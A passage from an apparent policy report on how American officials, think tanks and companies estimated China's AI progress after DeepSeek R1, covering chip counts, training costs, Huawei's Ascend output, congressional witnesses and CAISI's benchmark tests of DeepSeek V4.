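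The best-known claim about who knew comes from Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence and technology at Stanford. In an interview recorded in July 2025 by the Hoover Institution (2025), she said that R1 had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. She learned this at a meeting a few weeks after the release, when it was easy for them to say they had seen it coming. Ball's account partly supports the faculty. He writes that AI researchers had respected DeepSeek's papers for at least a year, but also that many observers assumed OpenAI's reasoning method was years ahead of any foreign competitor. Respecting DeepSeek's work is different from predicting that it would match o1 within months, and neither Zegart nor Ball names anybody who predicted that.

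Zegart gave no source for what she said about the CIA. Chip Usher, who works on intelligence at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants more spending on economic and technological intelligence, also thought the agencies had missed DeepSeek. He called this a guess and said he had not seen current reporting (The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*). What the agencies wrote about DeepSeek before January 2025 remains classified. An analyst may have described the company accurately in a paper that senior officials did not read, or read and discounted. The officials OpenAI briefed in 2024 served under President Biden, and many of those who had to react to R1 had been in office for a week. The public learned how far the doubts about Curveball had spread only because a commission read the files, and no public inquiry has done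 the same for DeepSeek.

### The experts of 2023

Some of the belief that China was far behind came from people who knew the subject well. In June 2023, three researchers on Chinese AI argued in *Foreign Affairs* that fears of China pulling ahead if America regulated its AI companies were overblown (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised that danger in the Senate in May, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, had called America's position "relatively precarious". Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, was publicly disagreeing with Altman.

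Their boldest claim was that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones. They attributed it to Chinese researchers they had spoken to, without saying how many. The best American model on the market was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, a later and better model. A Chinese company therefore needed at most 21 months to catch up with GPT-4, so the claim was too pessimistic about China. It looks somewhat better counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, because the upper limit is then 28 months.

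Allen judged DeepSeek's January 2025 models to be comparable to the best American models of the previous summer. In May 2025, Recorded Future (2025) estimated a lag of three to six months, and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gave the same range in 2026, after DeepSeek released V4.

They also wrote that Chinese developers depended on reproducing and adjusting foreign research. By 2025 this was partly right. DeepSeek had followed OpenAI into reasoning models, and Ball thought it had probably trained V3 partly on the output of OpenAI's models, because V3's responses often named OpenAI as its developer. But DeepSeek had also developed methods that American companies were expected to copy, and Allen counted some of its efficiency gains as new.

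The claim about chips proved more accurate. The three had found 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia chips and only three built with Chinese ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, and Liang said his company needed four times as much computing power as its foreign rivals for the same result. Toner made the same argument after R1, when she told *Fortune* that lifting the controls on Nvidia's chips would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*). The dependence on Nvidia has since weakened. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published "The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis", an analysis of DeepSeek's support for Huawei's chips.

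Their predictions about censorship and regulation were less accurate. They expected developers to struggle to build a chatbot that stayed within the Communist Party's limits and still answered most questions normally. DeepSeek's chatbot avoided the forbidden subjects, and Americans still downloaded it in huge numbers. They also warned that a draft rule requiring companies to verify the accuracy of their training data could cause serious problems. The Chinese government softened the rule before it took effect that August.

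Toner, Xiao and Ding could hardly have assessed DeepSeek, which was about a month old when their article appeared and was funded by a hedge fund rather than by the investors and large technology companies that outsiders were watching. Their main conclusion, that China was not about to surge ahead, was still correct in January 2025. They erred mainly in placing China too far behind and in using history to support that estimate. They cited the bomber and missile gaps, in which Americans had overestimated the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had reasoned the same way about the missile gap, and he happened to be right.

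Jeffrey Ding, one of the three, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony, mostly concerned *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through the whole economy. Ding divided the measures in an international innovation index into those for inventing new technology and those for spreading it. China's average world rank was 13.8 for invention, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He told the senators that these findings applied to economic growth and had less bearing on other questions of national security.

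R1 is weak evidence on whether Ding was right about diffusion, because one company's excellent model does not show how many Chinese factories and clinics use AI. By his figures, China was nearly as good as the United States at inventing things, so a senator who remembered them should have been less surprised than most. But Ding also quoted his article's line that China trailed by "years, not months", and he advised the committee that the American lead should endure. A senator who had read the article and then heard the testimony could easily have mistaken the repeated estimate for two independent ones.

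### Why the evidence did not change minds

SemiAnalysis, AI researchers and people who followed Chinese technology were watching DeepSeek well before January 2025. The public evidence that anyone in the government was doing so is slight. The Cipher Brief cited reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. Budd (2025), a senator's letter to the Pentagon's chief information officer, cited a news story that staff had used it for days before the Pentagon blocked it. But people who try a chatbot at work are not necessarily assessing the company behind it. The intelligence agencies spent most of their effort on traditional security threats, so they may well have paid little attention to a company of about 150 people owned by a hedge fund. On the public record, it remains possible that nobody at the agencies was watching DeepSeek.

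Officials heard from OpenAI and senators heard from Ding, but perhaps no one asked the people who knew. OpenAI knew how good its own model was but misjudged who would match it, and Ding had given his answer sixteen months before R1. If officials erred here, it was probably by consulting a company about its own lead and by keeping an expert's estimate after it was out of date. The Cipher Brief argued that intelligence officers face heavy paperwork before they can consult American companies, which would have discouraged them from asking. No source shows whether any agency asked the Stanford faculty.

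The third possibility is that the warning existed but did not reach officials. A policy writer who worked in Washington recalled in the newsletter From the New World, "At no point in 2024 did I hear DeepSeek mentioned in Washington." He thought common knowledge among researchers took about two years to reach Washington. That is one person's impression, and DeepSeek was only 20 months old. Officials had eight months to notice the V2 paper, two months to notice the test results for the R1 preview, and less than four weeks to react to V3, which was released between Christmas and a change of administration.

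Investors are a useful comparison because they needed no security clearance and stood to lose money. They had the V3 cost figure in December and R1 on January 20, yet Nvidia's shares did not fall sharply until January 27. Allen attributes the sudden attention partly to ordinary users, who had never seen a free chatbot show its reasoning before, and partly to the company being Chinese. The first explanation in Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* is the assumption that America's lead was insurmountable. Little new technical evidence appeared in that last week. People changed their minds when they saw others doing so, much as the cascade models predict.

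The third explanation fits the public dates best. The evidence was available and some specialists understood it, but their knowledge did not change an assumption that officials, investors and even OpenAI shared. Better access to secrets would have helped little, since the relevant papers were free to download.

### The $6 million model

Once officials were paying attention, the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $6 million spread quickly. On January 27, President Trump told House Republicans that he had been reading about a Chinese company with a much less expensive method, and that this was good because it meant spending less money.

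The $5.576 million figure comes from DeepSeek's V3 report of December 2024, so it describes V3 and not R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion *tokens*, the fragments of words that language models read. This took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, and later stages of training added 124,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek warned in the report that the figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips.

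Some people suspected DeepSeek of lying about the chip-hours it used to train V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* checked the figure by estimating how many operations the training required. At six operations per token for each of V3's 37 billion active parameters, the total was about 3 × 10²⁴. Spread over the reported chip-hours, that is around 340 trillion operations a second per chip, well under half of what an H800 can do. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek's numbers were "if anything high" for such a model.

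A fair comparison is therefore between final training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model that performed no better than V3, took 30.84 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Many people unfairly compared DeepSeek's final run with the entire budgets of American companies. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, which is consistent with the low cost of V3's final run. A company that ran 50,000 chips all year would have 438 million chip-hours, and V3's final run would use less than 1% of them.

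On April 8, 2025, Allen gave the House science committee the $5.576 million figure and most of the necessary warnings about it. He made one small error when he said the figure left out the fine-tuning after the main run. DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 chip-hours for that fine-tuning, worth $10,000.

The cost of R1 itself was unknown in January. Patel and colleagues noticed that the R1 paper did not mention computing power, and suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. A later version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reported that the company had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version and about 80 hours for R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create training data. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $295,000 on top of V3. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they leave out an unknown number of failed runs. They still weaken the idea that DeepSeek had kept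 quiet because the final runs were enormous.

### The 50,000 chips

The second number, which suggested the opposite, came from Alexandr Wang. On January 23 he told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," and added that the company could not admit it because of American export controls. The H100 was then one of Nvidia's best chips, and nobody could legally sell it to China. Wang gave no source. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview (Fortune (2025)). Musk's company xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, so he had reason to welcome the idea that good models need many chips. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* found mostly speculation behind such claims and no evidence that DeepSeek had smuggled anything.

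Over the next ten weeks, specialists repeated the number but applied it to different chips. Patel and colleagues, who estimated about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's *Hopper* generation, warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. The generation also includes the H800, which was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and the weaker H20, which was still legal in January 2025. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research center, reported only the part of the estimate that covered the H100 and H800.

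| Source | What DeepSeek had | Banned H100s implied |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, January 23 | about 50,000 H100s | about 50,000 |
| Heim and Huang, late January | reportedly 50,000 H800s | none |
| Patel and colleagues, January 31 | about 50,000 Hopper chips | about 10,000 |
| CSET, February | at least 20,000 Hopper chips | at least 10,000 |
| Allen, April 8 | 50,000 Hopper chips | at least 10,000 |

Each account of DeepSeek's chips would teach an official a different lesson about export controls. If Wang was right, smugglers had defeated the controls. If DeepSeek had only H800s, the rules had left a gap that the government had since closed. If SemiAnalysis was right, most of the chips were legal, and the main remedy would be to ban the H20 as well.

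The five sources also corroborate each other much less than they seem to. CSET and Allen both cited SemiAnalysis, which Allen told the committee relied on anonymous industry sources. Wang may have been repeating the same estimate but naming the wrong chip, since SemiAnalysis had been discussing DeepSeek for months.

DeepSeek's statement that it trained on H800s is weak evidence, because a company that had used smuggled H100s would have said the same. Allen gave the committee a better argument, which he credited to the analyst Ben Thompson. Many of DeepSeek's techniques are designed to get around slow connections between chips, the only way the H800 is worse than the H100. A company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to develop them. This suggests that DeepSeek did train V3 on H800s, though it might have used H100s for other work.

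In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia (summarized in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*). The official may have had secret evidence, but an attempt to buy chips is not evidence of how many arrived. The 50,000 figure remains an estimate, and DeepSeek and its founder have confirmed only the 10,000 A100s and the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained V3.

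## Who supplies estimates of Chinese AI today

In early 2025, CSET and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank where Gregory Allen works, both took their estimate of DeepSeek's chips from SemiAnalysis. In late 2026, officials still turn to all three for information about Chinese AI. They also hear from the intelligence agencies, the testers at CAISI, RAND, the Carnegie Endowment, the research group Epoch AI, a few newsletter writers who read Chinese, and American AI companies. Each of these suppliers observes a small part of China's AI directly and relies on others for most of the rest.

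### What each supplier sees and who pays for it

| Supplier | What it sees best | Who pays | What might bend its estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepts, informants, satellite images | Congress | A missed threat costs them more than a false alarm |
| CAISI | Released models, which it runs itself | Commerce Department | The department also promotes American AI |
| RAND | Chip supply, and secret material on some projects | Mostly federal agencies | Its clients choose many of the questions |
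| CSET | Chinese documents, patents, research papers | Foundations | Former staff helped to shape the chip controls |
| Carnegie | Chinese policy debates, researchers' careers | An endowment and donors | No obvious stake in the size of the gap |
| CSIS | What officials and executives say in private | Companies, foundations, governments | Private sources have their own aims |
| Epoch AI | Company accounts, chip specifications, published models | Foundations, some contracts | It can count only what leaves a public trace |
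| SemiAnalysis | The chip supply chain, through industry contacts | Subscribers and clients | Surprising numbers attract subscribers |
| ChinAI, ChinaTalk | Chinese articles and interviews | Readers, some sponsors | They depend on what Chinese companies choose to make public |
| US AI companies | Their own models and the records of who uses them | Customers and investors | Fear of China can bring money and protection |

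Whether a supplier gains from a high or a low estimate depends on what it is estimating. OpenAI or Anthropic may get more government support if Chinese models look strong. Nvidia gains if Huawei's chips look strong, because it can then argue that China will manage without American chips, so the United States may as well sell them. Officials who designed the chip controls look better if Huawei's output is low. SemiAnalysis sells to investors who lose money if its numbers are wrong. That should give it a reason to be accurate, but its clients can't check most of its numbers about China.

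Politics can also affect which subjects a supplier covers. Defense One reported that the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment had no meaningful discussion of the use of AI in election interference or disinformation, which intelligence chiefs had stressed in 2024. The Trump administration had meanwhile dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation.

Three of the suppliers share a donor. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $55 million to start CSET in 2019 and has also supported Epoch AI and some of RAND's AI research. Its staff worry about very powerful AI and think computing power matters a great deal. The shared funding may lead the three to ask similar questions, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

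### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, designs the Ascend chips that many Chinese AI companies use in place of Nvidia's. Its main chip of 2025, the 910C, combines two *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. American rules bar the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making such dies for Huawei and foreign companies from selling China the best memory. To estimate Huawei's output, an analyst has to know how many dies it got from TSMC despite the rules, how many the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make, and how much memory is in stock.

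CSIS published Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* on March 7, 2025. Unnamed government officials had told him that TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's shell companies and that Huawei now had them all. He calculated that, if this was true, Huawei had enough dies for a million 910Cs. Industry sources told him that only about 75% survived packaging, which would leave about 750,000.

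The claim then spread and changed. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.*, accurately described it in *Fortune* as a CSIS allegation. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* attributed it to Taiwanese officials, perhaps because Allen had quoted one on a related point. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* presented a one-time stock of dies as an ability to manufacture chips. A second CSIS paper, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, gave two million as the number Huawei had "reportedly" obtained. An official who had all five documents would still be relying only on what a few unnamed people told Allen.

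In April Reuters published a higher estimate by Lennart Heim of RAND, almost three million dies. SemiAnalysis later gave a figure of more than 2.9 million. It may have made its own count or used the same information.

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave a House subcommittee a much lower number for finished chips. He said Huawei's capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he was answering lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground. He warned them not to take comfort in the figure. The department did not publish its calculation.

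In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei would produce 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times the 200,000 estimate, which they called "significantly off the mark". By their account, Huawei had relied on dies from TSMC through 2024 and 2025, and China had also bought about 13 million stacks of memory. Samsung had shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between Washington's announcement of the memory ban and its enforcement.

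Both figures could be right. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Kessler would then have been estimating how many chips China could make without foreign parts, while SemiAnalysis was estimating how many chips Chinese AI companies would get that year. A member of Congress who heard only Kessler had no way to know that his figure might exclude chips with foreign parts.

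Huawei's revenue offers a rough check that none of these analysts used. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). That is about $9,400 per chip if it sold 800,000, but $37,500 if it sold 200,000, well above the roughly $25,000 that Nvidia charged for the H100, a better chip. Some of the revenue may have come from complete servers, but 200,000 looks too low for total sales.

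Later in September, unnamed people who knew Huawei's plans gave another account of them, which appeared in The Japan Times (2025), Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) and a blog of IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers. They said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. It had told customers it could sell them 200,000 by the end of 2025 and would keep about 100,000 for itself. The 200,000 covers only one model and only outside buyers, so it does not confirm Kessler's similar figure.

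On December 8 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than any it had allowed before. Bloomberg reported that officials had relied partly on an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), disputed the estimate in a letter to the Commerce Secretary and asked to see the evidence. Six months earlier the administration had given Congress a figure of 200,000. Each figure suited what officials were doing when they cited it, first defending the controls and then relaxing them.

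Nobody has shown where "a few million" came from. SemiAnalysis had written in September that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had an unlimited supply of memory, and anyone who dropped that condition could have ended up with a figure in the millions.

Moolenaar's committee can ask for secret briefings, but he cites press reports, SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and an investment website in his footnotes. He cited a Reuters article for his statement that Huawei promotes the 910C as a real competitor to Nvidia's chips, but the article's headline was about Huawei's chief executive accusing the United States of exaggerating the company's achievements.

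McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, set the competing estimates side by side that month. But he credited SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, while its September report gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs for 2026. He may have used a different SemiAnalysis report. He treated 800,000 as an extreme assumption, double the highest public estimate. This doesn't affect his main conclusion, because by his calculation even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. But his readers would have thought that SemiAnalysis roughly agreed with the Commerce Department.

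### The 2026 figures and their common ancestors

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2025 figure comes largely from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI says in its documentation that it combines other analysts' numbers for Huawei and trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work is so detailed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* then took its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

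Epoch AI did more of the work behind the 2026 figure itself, and anyone can follow the steps. It starts with SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes that 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes, reached Huawei. Huawei's earlier chips used about 122 million gigabytes, allowing for packaging failures. The remaining 45 million would make about 280,000 910Cs, at 128 gigabytes each and with one in five lost in packaging. The 80% is a guess. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, the remaining memory would make only 150,000 chips, and if it got 90%, 410,000.

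Epoch AI adds 150,000 more 910Cs, because smuggled memory left part of the stock unused in 2025, and 320,000 of a new chip, the 950DT, which needs high-bandwidth memory. The other 750,000, half the total, are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that China can make in quantity. The 750,000 figure is Huawei's own plan, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. The match is weaker support than it seems, because both figures draw on Huawei's expectations.

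SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory. It was about right on the scarce, faster kind, since Epoch AI thinks Chinese suppliers will produce enough for 240,000 chips. But it dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models and did not foresee that Huawei would build a chip around it. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply still could not keep up with demand, though saying so also advertises its chips.

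These disagreements hardly matter for some decisions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 2026 output to 23 million. Even if Huawei made three million chips, it would produce less than 8% of Nvidia's computing power. The count matters more to an official who wants to know what Chinese companies can train, but she also needs to count smuggled and rented chips.

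ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague working separately estimated how much Chinese models would need and reached nearly the same number. The second method adds some support, but with a range that wide, such a close match is partly luck. ChinaTalk had raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of a single smuggling plot.

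A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's own total for chips inside China, excluding those rented abroad, is about 1.8 million. The Chinese government may have inflated or misjudged its figure, but that figure doesn't come from SemiAnalysis.

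Chips get this much attention partly because people can count them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure whatever is easy to quantify. The same paper proposes computing power as the main measure of the competition. It counts 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones.

### Claims that Chinese companies copied

Officials depend on the American companies for evidence of distillation, because only they can see who has been querying their models. On January 29, 2025, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, but it published no data. Allen, like Ball, was persuaded that distillation had occurred because DeepSeek models identified themselves as OpenAI's, but a model trained on the web could pick up OpenAI's name from the many pages that ChatGPT wrote.

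In February 2026, Anthropic published more detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and account data, in some cases with help from other companies. It did not release records that outsiders could check.

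If each exchange was about 2,000 tokens long, DeepSeek's share would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the text it used to train V3. But volume can be misleading, because a small amount of good data can improve a model a lot late in training. DeepSeek greatly improved some smaller models with about 800,000 examples written by R1. Based on Anthropic's figures, copying could have helped MiniMax a good deal and DeepSeek much less.

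DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in 2025, during *Nature*'s peer review of the R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had trained on web pages and so had probably absorbed some of those models' output. The three companies that Anthropic later accused did not immediately reply to reporters.

The House Select Committee had already concluded in April 2025, partly from what OpenAI told it, that DeepSeek had very likely copied American models unlawfully. A year later it held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) agreed that the copying was serious and that the government should prevent it. But he said it did not fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese companies had published techniques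 that American researchers recognized as original. The agencies' joint warning and the House Homeland Security Committee's finding on copying came later that year.

Chan also mentioned that American AI companies now share information about distillation, which should help them catch offenders. Reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may therefore contain the same evidence, and all three compete with the companies they accuse.

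### How small the circle is

Nine outside experts testified about Chinese AI, or the chips behind it, at six congressional hearings in 2025 and 2026. The list is incomplete, but it gives an idea of which experts Congress hears from.

| Date | Witness | Organization | Earlier government post |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 and December 2, 2025 | Gregory Allen | CSIS | Pentagon's AI center |
| June 25, 2025 | Jack Clark | Anthropic | none |
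| June 25, 2025 | Mark Beall | AI Policy Network | Pentagon's AI center |
| June 25, 2025 | Thomas Mahnken | Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments | Pentagon |
| November 20, 2025 | Chris McGuire | Council on Foreign Relations | National Security Council |
| November 20, 2025 | Dean Ball | Foundation for American Innovation | White House science office |
| January 14, 2026 | Jon Finer | Yale Law School | Deputy national security adviser |
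| January 14, 2026 | Matt Pottinger | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Deputy national security adviser |
| April 16, 2026 | Kyle Chan | Brookings | none |

Seven of the nine had worked in the executive branch, and none had made a career of building AI models. Jon Finer told the committee that he had spent most of the past 17 years working on national security at the State Department and the White House (*Written Statement of Jon Finer*, 2026). At the same hearing, Pottinger tried to dispel "myths" that he thought were misleading policymakers (FDD, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026).

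Allen told the House in April that many of his remarks came from his March report, which included the figure of two million dies. In December he cited several of his think tank's papers to the Senate. A staff member who filed the report and both testimonies would have three documents based on one man's research.

The witnesses did not all agree. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, called controls on chips and chipmaking tools one of the most powerful instruments Washington has. Chan thought they had slowed China for now but might speed up its chip industry in the long run. Analysts at CSIS also disagreed. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, its data fellow Yasir Atalan saw R1 as a reason to replace blanket controls with narrower ones, while Allen expected the controls to have their greatest effect in the years ahead.

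Far fewer people produce these numbers than quote them. Heim, the source of the three-million-die figure, and Konstantin Pilz helped write the Epoch AI study that Moolenaar cited for America's share of the world's computing power. Pilz also wrote a RAND report with Chan and Jimmy Goodrich, whom Allen quotes as a CSIS associate. Saif Khan, who had worked on chip controls at CSET and then in the Commerce Department, commented on Epoch AI's 2026 Huawei estimate.

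Davis (2025), in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, sees a clique in this. He lists CSET people who moved into government under President Biden, among them Khan, Emily Weinstein and Will Hunt at the Commerce Department and Ben Buchanan at the White House. He also names Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET and now head of RAND, who earlier directed IARPA, the agency that funded the forecasting tournaments. Davis argues that they bet on computing power, that DeepSeek proved them wrong, and that they faced no consequences for the mistake, whereas Nvidia's investors lost money at once.

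Davis makes a good point about accountability, since nobody scores these advisers' forecasts. DeepSeek is weaker support for the rest of his argument, because its founder named the chip ban as his main problem. Davis also infers that the group has hidden members because, he says, a Homeland Security board didn't list its personnel on its webpage, but the department had announced the board's members in April 2024. He concedes that a CSET analyst, Jack Corrigan, warned in December 2024 that betting on huge models could expose the country to a surprise from China.

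A defender of hiring from CSET could answer that the government needs people who understand chips and has few. Allen put the export control bureau's staff at under 600 and its budget at just under $200 million. He wanted the bureau to have more skilled staff and more help from the intelligence agencies, which had done such work well in the Cold War. According to Legis1, Kessler asked Congress for another $215 million in July 2026 and called his enforcement unit overburdened. Hiring from CSET was one way to get knowledge the bureau lacked. But if Davis is right that CSET's alumni shaped the 2022 rules, they shared in the failure to foresee the H800.

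Congress, then, hears a fair range of opinion on policy from people who mostly share a few sets of numbers.

### Other governments

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has tested some American companies' models before their release, so it knows things about the American side of the US-China gap that most American intelligence analysts do not. Its chief scientist came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. The institute and the US government produced a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a third government that counted separate British and American opinions would be counting the same assessment twice.

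Britain's record on secret matters is less encouraging. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported in 2023 that the resources devoted to the threat from China had been "completely inadequate". The committee was judging the whole effort and did not single out AI.

European governments can turn to the Berlin-based Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), which China sanctioned in 2021. Its *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* describes Chinese AI chips as still behind Nvidia's and Chinese models as catching up with American ones. American analysts say much the same. The MERICS researchers read Chinese sources themselves, so their agreement probably adds some evidence, though they also read the American reports.

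Much less is public about how Beijing's advisers judge American AI. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI with a single lecturer, Professor Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi Jinping told the members to recognize the gaps in China's basic theory and key technologies. The party did not publish the lecture, so outsiders can't tell how large Zheng thought the gaps were.

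Chinese developers have been more open. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, said that China's gap with the United States might be growing. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Both wanted more computing power, so they had reason to make China look weak, just as an American company asking for help has reason to make China look strong. They also had less evidence for the comparison than their American counterparts, because American companies keep the weights of their best models secret.

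## Testing Chinese models directly

Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an official who hears a claim about one of those models does not have to take an expert's word for it.

In the summer of 2026 such checks took days or weeks. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model on June 16. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested its hacking skills by June 25, when Axios reported their findings in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI finished a broader study on July 8. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how testers downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. They checked their setup by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published results, and they reproduced the company's scores.

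For released models, this largely removes the single point of failure. If CAISI makes a mistake, a foreign government or a private firm can run the same weights and find it. But as models grow, fewer organizations can run these checks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, so most university departments couldn't run it.

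### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to the models that had surprised Washington in January 2025. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The testers used nine sets of tasks, called *benchmarks*, in five fields. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

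| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 285 security puzzles | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real bugs | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience: olympiad and doctoral problems | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
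| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and nearly tied it on a fifth. It fell well behind on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so a developer can't train a model on their answers.

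### From test scores to months

To combine the nine results, CAISI used an approach based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

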